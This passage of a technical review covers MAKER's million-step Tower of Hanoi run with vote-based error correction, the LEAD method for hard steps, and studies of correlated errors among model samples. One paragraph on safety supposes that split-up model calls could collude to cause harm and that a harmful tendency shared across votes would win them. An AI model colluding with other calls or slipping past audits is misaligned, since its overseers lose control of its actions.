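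All of these figures are projections. Meyerson and colleagues do not report what they paid for the run, and neither does *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose AI lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin. The actual cost may have been lower than projected if the researchers used the batch discount, or higher because they let some answers run long to study them.

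### In sequence or in rounds

The paper leaves unclear whether the million steps ran one after another. MAKER's algorithm is sequential, since each call needs the position that won the previous vote. An animation of the run also shows the steps in sequence, with a little under half finished at step 479,806 and the rest pending.

Other details suggest that the researchers ran the puzzle in rounds, each time collecting one more answer for every undecided step at once, using positions that a program had worked out beforehand. They report how many steps remained undecided after each round, and say that they used a higher token limit in the first two rounds of voting. Both descriptions make most sense if a round covered the whole puzzle. They had already used positions known in advance for the calibration. Running the steps in sequence would also have taken two months at five seconds per step,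 and even the shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long.

The difference hardly affects the claim of zero errors. If the winning answer at every step matches the position worked out in advance, then each call received the same prompt it would have received in a sequential run. But the difference does affect how the result applies to other work, because in most long tasks nobody knows the later inputs until the earlier steps are finished, so the steps cannot run in rounds.

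### The result

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues limited answers to 750 tokens and replaced the lenient program with a strict one that discarded badly formed answers. The first vote at each step used a temperature of zero, so that the votes included the model's most likely answer, and later votes used 0.1. The system drew at least three answers for each step.

All 1,048,575 decisions were correct. Taking a single answer per step, at an error rate of one in 1,000, would have produced about a thousand errors. The same votes would also have given a perfect solution under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes, regardless of how many the other answers have.

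After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Nearly all the cost came from those three rounds, and Meyerson and colleagues describe the rest as negligible. If every step had an error rate of one in 1,000, about 3,100 steps would still be undecided after three votes, and about nine after five.

The same calculation also shows where the theory failed. If every step had this error rate, there would be only about a 3% chance that at least one step in the puzzle would need more than seven votes, but one step needed eighteen.

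### Step 10,241

At step 10,241, the correct answer competed with two wrong ones, both of which moved disk 13 onto the right peg.

If all eighteen votes went to these three answers and the correct one beat the runner-up by exactly the three votes the rule requires, the final tally was 8–5–5, 9–6–3 or 10–7–1. The correct answer therefore got between 44% and 56% of the votes, although the model was normally right on 99.9% of the puzzle's steps.

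Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the vote had ended and found that the correct answer's lead kept growing, so it was the most common answer at this step and voting could settle it. A margin of three still gives little protection. If the model's true probabilities were close to the middle tally, 9–6–3, a repeat of the vote would choose a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Eighteen votes are too few to estimate these probabilities precisely, and the extra samples suggest that they may have been better. But a single step like this could be more likely to make a second run fail than all the ordinary steps together, for which the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of success.

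A modified rule could accept an answer at once if the first three votes agree, and otherwise require a lead of twelve. At a step with the 9–6–3 probabilities, this would cut the chance of a wrong result from about 25% to about 5%. Only about 3,100 ordinary steps would need the extra votes, adding less than 1% to the cost of the run. Most of the remaining risk is that the first three votes agree on a wrong answer.

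Meyerson and colleagues saw no apparent reason for the high error rates at such steps, but the prompt may explain this one. It lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top without stating that order. The model has to infer it from an example in which three disks in their starting position appear as 3, 2, 1. At step 10,241, the list for the right peg began with 14 and ended with 2, and in the wrong answers the model treated the first number as the top disk. A sentence explaining the order might have prevented the problem. For future systems, Meyerson and colleagues propose varying the prompt's wording between votes so that a single misleading wording cannot affect all of them, but they did not try this in the experiment.

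### What red-flagging contributed

To study red-flagging, Meyerson and colleagues allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting and compared the long ones with the short ones. The error rate rose sharply once answers passed about 700 tokens, from about one in a thousand to about one in ten.

This makes length a good warning sign, but so few answers were this long that discarding them barely changed the average success rate. The required margin would still have been three with them included, so red-flagging would have made little difference according to the cost formula alone.

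The strict program made more difference at the steps where errors clustered. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps whose first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate and the votes were independent, the whole puzzle should have had no more than one or two. With the high token limit there were many more, especially when the lenient program read the answers. The strict program reduced the number. The errors were therefore not fully independent, and this is a much better test of independence than the earlier one on 10,000 steps because it covers every step of the puzzle. The temperatures may have contributed, since at zero and 0.1 the first two votes are close to being the same answer drawn twice.

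Meyerson and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a malformed answer is a sign of confused reasoning. The code in their appendix suggests a second explanation. The lenient program looks for the last move and the last position in the answer, adds a closing bracket if one is missing, and accepts whatever disks it finds. The strict program requires the correct format and also checks that the position contains each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, so it rejects even a perfectly formatted answer if the model dropped or repeated a disk while copying the lists.

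This is a check on the content, and it relies on the fact that disks never appear or disappear in the puzzle. The experiment compared the two programs as a whole, so it does not separate the improvement due to stricter formatting from the improvement due to counting the disks. Someone applying the method elsewhere could expect the full benefit only if their task has a similar rule that a program can check. Many tasks do. For example, the entries in a set of accounts must balance, and a sorted list must contain the same items as the original. But a programmer has to find such a rule and write the check for each kind of step.

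The strict program did not check that the disks on each peg were in a legal order, and such a check would have rejected both wrong answers at step 10,241. More checks of this kind would make the run more reliable, but they would also shift work from the model to the program, because a program that checks an answer against the rules and the procedure has enough information to make the move itself.

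### What a single run can show

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, since even a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The votes are more informative. At almost every step the first three answers agreed and there was little risk of error, so most of the uncertainty lies in the steps where they disagreed. Drawing a hundred more answers at each of about 3,100 such steps would take about 310,000 calls, a tenth as many as the original run, and would give a much better estimate of the chance that a second run would succeed.

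No second full-length run appears in the paper or in Cognizant's announcement. mpesce provides code that follows the published algorithm and includes settings for repeating the experiment, but reports no million-step run either. Its worked example has three disks and takes seven moves. The documentation lists three to four million calls and 99.8% valid votes among the original paper's results, but neither figure appears in the paper. It also gives an estimate of several hours for the full run, but the code handles the steps one after another, which would take twelve days even at one second per step.

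The experiment's conditions were also unusually favorable. The prompt supplied the procedure, so the run tested execution but not planning. Cognizant likewise describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan. The paper's only evidence on tasks that models must divide into steps themselves is a small test on multiplication.

The uniformity of the steps was just as important. The puzzle has only two kinds of step, and a person can see from the prompt that a model should manage both. The model's average performance on a sample of steps was therefore a good enough guide to nearly all the rest. In a task that mixes reading, calculation and judgement, a sample of the same size could miss a rare kind of step on which the model usually fails.

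Meyerson and colleagues also used the known answers to measure p, from which they chose the model and the margin. Without those answers, they could not have found out that long responses were unreliable, which is why they set the 750-token limit. That limit is specific to this puzzle and model, since a harder step could need 750 tokens of sound reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues accept that p may be harder to estimate in other tasks, but expect the estimates to be good enough for practical use. For tasks with no answer key, someone would have to mark a sample by hand. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain about one error, which is too few to tell whether the margin should be three or four.

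They also draw conclusions about safety from the experiment. If each call sees only a small part of the task, they argue, developers can restrict and audit it more easily, and the calls have less opportunity to work together to cause harm. They add that small models can do most of the work, which would avoid some of the dangers of more powerful ones. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Every vote also came from the same model, so a harmful tendency that appears in most of its answers at some step would win the vote like any other common error.

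### Why not write a program?

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that solving this puzzle doesn't take a million calls to a language model. Lawsen had already made this point about the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, where models that could not list the moves for a large puzzle could write a short program to print them. It applies even more clearly to MAKER, because the procedure in its prompt is practically a program already. The model carries out the procedure's two rules for about a tenth of a cent per move, and an ordinary computer could do the same for all twenty disks in about a second.

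*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM on the earlier Hanoi tests, gives a more general version of the argument. It acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but notes that people invented computers to do large, tedious calculations reliably. On this view, a good AI system would combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and people's occasional mistakes in basic arithmetic don't excuse the same mistakes in a machine.

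Meyerson and colleagues left out models with tools because they wanted to study what models could do by generating text alone. They also wanted to separate execution from the ability to find a strategy. Most tests mix the two, which makes it hard to tell which caused a failure. An easy puzzle with a known solution helps to separate them. The solution has no value in itself, and the experiment measures how reliably the system can follow instructions over a very long series of steps.

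This is a good answer about the measurement, but it does not support the stronger claim in Cognizant's announcement, which compares the result to quantum advantage and says that many agents working together achieved something no single model can. A single model allowed to write and run code can solve the twenty-disk puzzle, probably with one call. If relying on one program seems too risky, the system could ask for several and compare the lists of moves they print. That would still use voting, but with a few calls instead of three million.

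The method's practical value therefore depends on tasks whose steps a program cannot do, such as deciding what a paragraph in a contract means or whether two records describe the same person. Hanoi is easy both to program and to vote on because each step has one correct answer in one exact form, and a short rule produces it. Steps that require reading or judgement usually lack these features, so the votes are harder to compare and the success rate is harder to measure.

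Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be split into steps that are small and easy enough. They point out that every computation by a language model already consists of simple machine operations, and they hope that tasks can also be divided at some level above those operations, into steps that can be described in words. The machine operations give little support to this hope. Each one is simple, but its contribution to the answer depends on billions of others, and nothing guarantees an intermediate level at which each step needs only a short prompt.

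## Controlled tests in which voting fails on a few hard steps

A small step can still be hard. Pushkin and Abbé studied a puzzle whose steps are as short and well defined as those of the Tower of Hanoi, and found a few on which a capable model is wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely, because it favours the most common answer.

### One step below one half

Suppose a model answers a step correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. The formula for first-to-ahead-by-k voting, 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), then gives these results:

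| Margin k | Chance that the correct answer wins | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 23% | 8 |
| 5 | 12% | 19 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 48 |

A system with a margin of ten uses 48 samples and is wrong 98% of the time, but the long, contested vote could at least serve as a warning. If the model were wrong 95% of the time, even that warning would usually be missing, because the first three answers would agree on the mistake in 86% of votes.

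The whole task cannot succeed more often than its worst step. Suppose the model always gets 194 of a task's 195 steps right and has p = 0.4 on the remaining one. With k = 3, the task would succeed 23% of the time, and raising the margin k to 10 would lower its success rate to below 2%. The model's average success rate per step is 99.7%, and using that average for every step in the formula with k = 3 would give only about six failures in a million runs.

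*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of a correct majority vote on these hard steps falls to zero as the number of samples grows. At a success rate of 40%, voting fails this way only if enough of the wrong answers agree. If they are scattered, the correct answer can still get the most votes.

In a yes-or-no decision, all wrong votes agree with each other. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a test in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged coding work against the items of a rubric. On about 80% of the items the model was usually right, and voting made it nearly perfect. On the remaining 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because this group consisted of the items on which most of the model's nine calls were wrong. The 10.5% is more informative, since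 it means that the model gave the wrong verdict about nine times in ten on a fifth of the items.

### Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé used a puzzle from the set that Shojaee and colleagues gave to reasoning models. It has a row of squares, with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty square between them. Red pieces move only to the right and blue pieces only to the left. A piece can slide into the empty square from the square next to it, or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. The aim is to swap the two groups, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 143 for eleven pieces of each colour, 195 for thirteen and 323 for seventeen.

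With two pieces of each colour, one position on the way is red, empty, red, blue, blue. The first blue piece should jump left over the red one, which gives red, blue, red, empty, blue. A careless move can block the row permanently, so Pushkin and Abbé put a complete strategy in the prompt: find the empty square, list the legal moves (never more than four), work out the row after each, and reject any move that leaves one of three blocking patterns. In one of these patterns, two red pieces are directly to the right of the empty square, and no blue piece can jump over both. The model had to give its move and the whole new row without using tools.

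They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking on this puzzle and on Hanoi. Most success rates come from 50 runs, but they used 25 for DeepSeek and for the stepwise methods on Hanoi to save money.

Splitting the task helped every model on both puzzles, and shorter context alone does not explain the gain. In iterative restart, the model gets the current position, makes as many moves as it can, and then starts again from the new position with an empty context. This keeps the context short, but the model still writes several moves in one answer, and it did much worse than with atomic decomposition, which uses one call per move. In another test, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did worse on a larger puzzle when they first solved the version with two pieces of each colour in the same answer. Both results support MAKER's choice to show the model only what the current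 step needs.

### Where the errors fall

Pushkin and Abbé then estimated the error rate at each step. They drew 25 answers per step from o4-mini on Hanoi and found no step with an error rate of 8% or more with up to twelve disks. Twelve disks take only 4,095 moves, so this doesn't rule out rare exceptions like step 10,241 of the million-step run.

In the Checkers Jumping test, which drew 50 answers per step, most steps had almost no errors. But with twelve or more pieces of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and GPT-5.2 had similar peaks in its error rate at fifteen.

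On the hard steps, the model picks the right move but miscounts a long row of identical pieces when it writes out the result. With thirteen pieces of each colour, o4-mini tended to lose a red piece when another red piece joined a long red block, making its row one square too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece to a long blue block, making its row too long. Pushkin and Abbé connect this with a known weakness of transformers, the type of network behind these models, in copying long sequences of the same symbol. In Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong moves.

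These miscounts also often give the same wrong answer. At one of GPT-5.2's hardest steps with thirteen pieces, 100 samples contained only two different answers, one given 78 times and the other 22. This is roughly the worst case that Meyerson and colleagues assumed for their formulas, in which every sample gives either the correct answer or the same wrong one.

To test the limits of voting, Pushkin and Abbé ran o4-mini with 32 votes at every step on three versions of the task: finding the move and writing the new row, only finding the move, and only writing the new row after being given the move. The success rate for the full step was close to the rate for writing the row alone. They call this limit the atomic competence barrier. Voting removed most of the errors in choosing a move, but it could not make up for the model's inability to carry out the move.

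### How LEAD works

In atomic decomposition, a wrong step can't be corrected, because the next call receives only the new position and must continue from it. Pushkin and Abbé's method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), restores a little context at the steps where the model's answers conflict.

At each step, the system first draws several one-step answers, usually as many as there are pieces of each colour. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. If they don't, it draws rollouts, which are answers that cover several steps (eight in the main tests). Some rollouts start from the current position, and others start one or two positions earlier. A rollout that starts earlier must first repeat the steps the system has already accepted. If it doesn't, the system discards it and draws another. The first new step in each surviving rollout counts as one vote, and the system keeps drawing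 rollouts until one answer leads by three votes.

The earlier starts matter because a step that is hard from one position may be easy from another. With fifteen pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2's hardest step was number 63. Rollouts got that step right 50% of the time when they started there, 74% when they started one step earlier, and 100% when they started two steps earlier.

Rollouts from step 62 got that step right 74% of the time, and their accuracy stayed at that level for the steps that followed, so it seems that nearly every rollout that got step 62 right also got step 63 right. Once the system discards the rollouts that contradict the accepted step 62, almost all the rest are correct. With equal numbers of votes from the three starting points, the correct answer to step 63 would get about five votes in six, and a margin of three would choose it about 99% of the time, compared with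 half the time using votes from step 63 alone.

### Results against voting

With one answer per step, o4-mini could not reliably solve puzzles with more than eleven pieces of each colour. The table compares the two methods that add redundancy. The three Qwen rows are ordered by increasing puzzle size.

| Model and puzzle size | Voting with k = 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 76% | 100% |
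| o4-mini, 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, smallest | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, middle | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, largest | 0% | 60% |

At size 13, o4-mini with voting failed every time on a 195-step task, although the much weaker gpt-4.1-mini had completed a million steps of Tower of Hanoi under the same voting rule.

The voting formula suggests that the failures at sizes 11 and 12 are of different kinds. If a single hard step caused all the failures at size 11, the 76% success rate implies that p at that step is about 0.6, and a margin of ten would raise the success rate to about 98%. If there were several such steps, each would be easier and a larger margin would help even more. At size 12, a single hard step would need a p of about 0.37 to give the 16% success rate, and a margin of ten would reduce that rate to less than 1%. The final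 success rates alone don't show which case applies, but the step-by-step error rates do, because some steps have error rates above one half from size 12 on.

Puzzle size doesn't reliably predict where voting will fail. With GPT-5.2, voting succeeded at sizes 14 and 16 but failed at 15 and 17. A developer who tested the system at size 16 could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was safe at 15. LEAD also did better with o4-mini at size 13 than at 12, although some of that difference may be chance.

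The smallest puzzle given to Qwen is the clearest case against using LEAD everywhere. Voting solved it in every run and LEAD in only 84%, a gap too large to be explained by chance with 50 runs each. Because voting never failed, no step can have had a high error rate, so LEAD's first round was extremely unlikely to produce a unanimous wrong answer. The errors almost certainly came from the rollouts, in which the model writes eight steps in one answer and so has more chances to go wrong than when it writes one. This puzzle had no hard step to justify that risk.

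### Which parts of LEAD matter

Pushkin and Abbé also removed parts of LEAD one at a time. These are the success rates with rollouts from two starting points:

| Version | o4-mini, size 12 | o4-mini, size 13 | GPT-5.2, size 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LEAD | 56% | 76% | 100% |
| Rollouts end at the step under vote | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Rollouts may contradict accepted steps | 64% | 52% | 80% |
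| Rollouts start only at the current position | 4% | 0% | 60% |

The earlier starting points help most. Without them, o4-mini did no better at size 13 than with ordinary voting, even though it still looked eight steps ahead. This fits the figures for step 63. When the model looks ahead from a hard step, it still faces the same position, but when it starts earlier, it works from a different row and may not make the same miscount. Meyerson and colleagues proposed varying the wording of the prompt between votes with a similar aim.

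Looking past the current step also matters, though less consistently. With three starting points instead of two, GPT-5.2 solved every size-15 puzzle even when the rollouts ended at the step being voted on, but o4-mini's success rate at size 13 fell from 84% to 24%. Discarding contradictory rollouts made the smallest difference. The result at size 12 was slightly better without this filter, but the difference is well within chance.

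LEAD lowers the chance of accepting a wrong step but cannot undo one. Once LEAD accepts a wrong step, its rule against contradicting accepted steps keeps the rollouts that repeat the mistake and discards those that would have corrected it.

### When the model agrees on a mistake

LEAD finds the hard steps by looking for disagreement among one-step answers. If the model makes the same mistake in every answer, the system accepts it immediately without running a rollout. At a 97% error rate, seventeen answers would all be wrong about 60% of the time.

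Pushkin and Abbé had this problem with GPT-5.2 at size 17 and Qwen at size 16, where the usual settings would have given a success rate near zero. For these two cases they generated a pool of 70 answers for each step and drew from it 70 times, putting each answer back before the next draw. They started the rollouts if even one of the 70 draws disagreed with the rest. The change worked, but the results make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, they knew from the error rates that the usual number of answers would be too small, which a user without an answer key would not know. Second, all the runs at those sizes drew on the same pools, so they were less independent than fresh attempts. Even with 70 draws, a correct answer that appeared only once in a pool would be missed 37% of the time.

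Other evidence also suggests that agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 198 science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Majority voting did harm on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. Setting the number of votes for each question by how much the samples agreed changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with always taking 64 votes. Agreement did not track correctness, and the weaker model was no more accurate when its samples agreed more. Most of the questions were too hard for these models, and the Llama model was close to guessing, so the effect should be milder on a puzzle where most steps are easy. However, LEAD still relies on agreement for the few hard steps.

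### What LEAD costs

Pushkin and Abbé estimated the average number of tokens for one solution with o4-mini:

| Puzzle size | One answer per step | Voting with k = 3 | LEAD | LEAD compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 315,000 | 970,000 | 3.8 million | 3.9 times |
| 12 | 384,000 | 1.3 million | 5.6 million | 4.4 times |
| 13 | 460,000 | 1.5 million | 7.0 million | 4.7 times |

Across all the models and sizes, LEAD used between about 4 and 21 times as many tokens as voting.

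Most of these tokens go to the search for hard steps. At size 13, LEAD draws thirteen one-step answers at every step, which takes about 6.0 million tokens and leaves only about a seventh of the total for the rollouts. Stopping the first round as soon as two answers disagree would save few tokens, because on most steps all the answers agree. The high end of the range probably reflects the cases with 70 answers per step, whereas voting usually needs three.

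LEAD costs more than voting, but on a task with hard steps it provides an improvement that no number of extra votes can. If the task has no hard steps, LEAD costs several times as much and may also be less reliable, as Qwen's result on the smallest puzzle shows.

### Other ways to deal with a hard step

Pushkin and Abbé suggest changing the notation so that the model never has to copy a long row of identical symbols. The prompt could give every piece its own name, from R1 and B1 upwards, or number the squares. They did not test this. The idea is promising because Hanoi already uses numbered disks and had low error rates, and the change would use only some extra tokens.

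Counting the pieces would take even less computation. Every row must contain n red pieces, n blue pieces and one empty square, and the typical errors of both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 break this rule. MAKER's strict program made the same kind of check by requiring each disk to appear exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé used MAKER's voting rule in their comparison but included no such check. If all the errors at a step with p = 0.4 were miscounts, the check would remove them all, and the system would need an average of 2.5 samples for each valid vote.

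A program could also write the new row, so that the model only has to choose the move. This should remove most of the hard steps, since writing the row was what limited o4-mini. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* gives a validator for the puzzle that does this. It keeps its own copy of the row, checks each move against the rules and applies it, and the work per move does not grow with the length of the row. Such programs also need care, because the published version rejects a jump only if the middle square is empty and would therefore let a piece jump over one of its own colour.

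Where no program can check or carry out a step, the system could use its compute for longer thinking instead of more votes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model. In its example, voting does better if the samples' errors are independent or weakly correlated, and a single longer answer does better if the correlation is 0.5 or higher. These thresholds are only illustrative because the example assumes a particular rate at which thinking reduces errors. Still, the model gives some reason to use longer thinking on hard steps, where the samples share a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé ran atomic decomposition with o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low effort, so some steps that were hard in this experiment might be easier for the same models at a higher setting.

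Their other proposal, also untested, is to mix models that have different hard steps. If one model has p = 0.3 at a step, another has p = 0.95, and each supplies half the votes, the correct answer gets about 62.5% of them. Voting would then choose it about 82% of the time with a margin of three and about 99% with a margin of ten, compared with 7% for the first model alone with a margin of three. The typical mistakes of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 would also split the wrong votes between different answers, because one loses a red piece and the other adds a blue one. The gain disappears at any step where both models usually give the same wrong answer.

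## Measurements of how often samples and models err together

The benefit of a mixed team or a larger vote depends on how often the voters err together. Researchers have measured this mostly on whole questions, such as exam items and yes-or-no judgements, where voters err together far more often than independent voters would.

### The effective number of votes

Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let γ be the correlation between the scores of two votes. It is 0 when the votes are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Among n independent votes, the share of correct ones has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation raises this to

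(1 + (n − 1)γ) · p(1 − p)/n

A smaller number of independent votes would have the same variance. That number is the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

However many votes the system draws, the effective number stays below 1/γ.

| Votes drawn | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

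*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical study of building reliable systems from unreliable problem-solvers, gives the example of γ = 0.1, where a thousand votes concentrate no better than about ten independent ones. The first ten votes are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the next 990 add the equivalent of less than five more.

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies around its average. It does not determine the chance that the majority is wrong, because voting can have quite different effects on two sets of questions with the same p and γ.

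### A floor on the majority's errors

Aksu explains the difference with a model in which a factor S stands for everything the voters have in common. In a long task, S could be the step itself, with its wording and its position of the disks. Once S is fixed, the votes are independent, and each is correct with probability p(S). The overall success rate p is the average of p(S), and the correlation comes from how much p(S) varies:

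γ = Var(p(S)) / (p(1 − p))

Samples from one prompt can err independently at each step and still have correlated errors over the whole run, because some steps are harder than others.

With more and more votes, the share of correct ones at a given S approaches p(S). The majority ends up right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. So as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches

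P(p(S) < 1/2)

This floor on the error rate is zero if no shared circumstance makes the voters wrong more often than right. In that case, correlation only increases the number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy.

Two sets of questions can have the same average success rate, 90%, and the same γ, 0.1, but different error rates after voting. In one set, p is 0.995 on half the questions and 0.805 on the other half. Enough votes will remove practically all errors, although getting below one error in 1,000 takes 19 votes per question, compared with 9 if p were 0.9 on every question. In the other set, p is 0.3 on one question in 41 and 0.915 on the rest. Voting settles on the wrong answer to that one question in 41, so the error rate stays at about 2.4% even with many votes.

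These figures assume each question has one right and one wrong answer. With several wrong answers, the floor is the share of questions on which one of them is more common than the right answer.

### Programs that failed together

Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 of the inputs more than one program failed. This was far more than they would expect if the programs failed independently, so they rejected the assumption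 of independence.

Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 why writing programs separately does not make their failures independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never meet can still make mistakes on the same ones. If a randomly chosen program fails half the time on 1% of the inputs and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. Two such programs would both fail on 25 inputs in a million if their failures were independent, but the actual number is 2,500.

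### Repeated samples from one model

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how 10,912 Americans from large surveys voted in three presidential elections. The prompt gave each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Each model answered five times per voter at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same vote in all five runs for 99.3–99.6% of the voters, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so for 84–90%.

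Claude was right about 85% of the time in the 2020 data. If each run had an independent 85% chance of being right about every voter, all five runs would have agreed on only 44% of voters. The reported figures imply a γ above 0.98 for Claude, so its five votes were worth hardly more than one independent vote. For Llama, γ was between about 0.6 and 0.9, which makes five votes worth 1.1 to 1.5 independent votes. Majority voting did not detectably change either model's largest error in a racial group's vote share.

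Predicting how people vote is close to the worst case for voting among samples. Some people vote against what their profile suggests, and the prompt contains nothing to identify them. The answers were also very short (Claude's were limited to 60 tokens), so the samples had little room to diverge.

A wider test produced similar results on questions that the models could in principle answer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on 1,557 cases. The models judged whether evidence supports a claim, whether the solution to a maths problem is right, whether a program works, or whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Each model judged every case once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7. Taking the majority of three samples from the same model lowered the average loss,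 a measure that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001. For comparison, majority votes in their main test had an average loss of about 0.6.

Li and Hai report latent correlations. They model each vote as a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff, and estimate the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. For repeated samples of one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. These values cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number, because a latent correlation is usually higher than γ, the correlation between the votes themselves. At 80% accuracy, for example, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a γ of about 0.37.

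*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which repeated runs of the same model tended to fail on the same questions. Three models read saved images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times per substance. On the seven substances with more than one statement, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed 30 times, in all ten runs on each of three substances. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance. Whenever a model failed on a substance, it did so in most of its runs, so a vote among those runs would not have corrected the result for any substance. Gemini and Qwen ran at temperature zero, which favours repetition, but GPT-5-mini ran at its default settings and never failed on these seven substances.

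Other results are more favourable to repeated sampling. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from self-consistency (sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common final answer) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It interprets this as a sign that errors are closer to independent than to perfectly correlated. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found gains with small Llama and Qwen models. Self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2% for a single chain of thought to 80.8%.

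Such gains rule out perfect correlation but do not show that the errors are nearly independent. If three votes were independent and each had a 74.2% chance of being right, the majority would be right 83.5% of the time, and more votes would raise that further. More likely, the test contains many questions where the model's answers vary but the right one is the most common, and others where the model keeps making the same mistake. Voting raises accuracy on the first group but not the second.

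The form of the answer also greatly affects how often samples agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often separate samples of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer, on a scale from 0 (independent answers) to 1 (complete agreement). They found about 0.97 on difficult four-choice questions and 0.51 on maths problems that required a number. Some of this agreement was on right answers, so the figures do not measure shared error. When they looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, extra samples soon stopped adding information on the maths problems too. However, wrong numbers that differ from each other are less likely to win a vote than a wrong option that many samples choose.

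### Votes from different models

Different models overlap less than repeats of the same one, though still a good deal. Li and Hai found average latent correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 between open models from different families, the first on cases that deserved approval and the second on those that did not. If the voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, their model gives the error rate of an unlimited majority as

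Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 13.9%, so unlimited votes remove less than a third of a single model's 20% error rate. The pairs of models varied widely, however. Over the range that covers the middle 90% of the measured correlations, between 21% and 90% of the single model's errors would remain.

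This floor is above zero whenever ρ is positive, because the normal distribution allows for circumstances in which nearly every voter is wrong. The measured average correlation is not enough to determine whether a particular task contains such circumstances.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 four-choice questions, checked by legal experts, to an actual vote of 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no rule for counting votes could have identified which one to trust. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions on which only one or two models failed may push that figure up, since a single failure counts as full agreement.

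The fifteen voters' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%, and the majority vote beat all but the four best. Given how unequal the voters were, Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Fifteen independent voters, each right 74.6% of the time, would produce a correct majority on about 98% of the questions, and comparing the vote with that figure shows the effect of correlation more clearly.

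The questions that nearly every model missed also show where shared errors come from. Some referred to a document that the prompt did not include, and others to court rulings too recent for the models to know. Models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above", and one question contained an error. Neither better models nor a more varied set of models would have solved all of these problems.

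In the hazard-statement experiment, the vote did much better because the models failed in different places. Across the seven substances with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini was right in all 70 runs, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote, which kept each statement that a majority reported, failed once in 70 runs and masked 36 of the 37 individual failures. It failed when a server error removed Gemini's answer, so that a statement counted only if both remaining models reported it, and Qwen had left one out.

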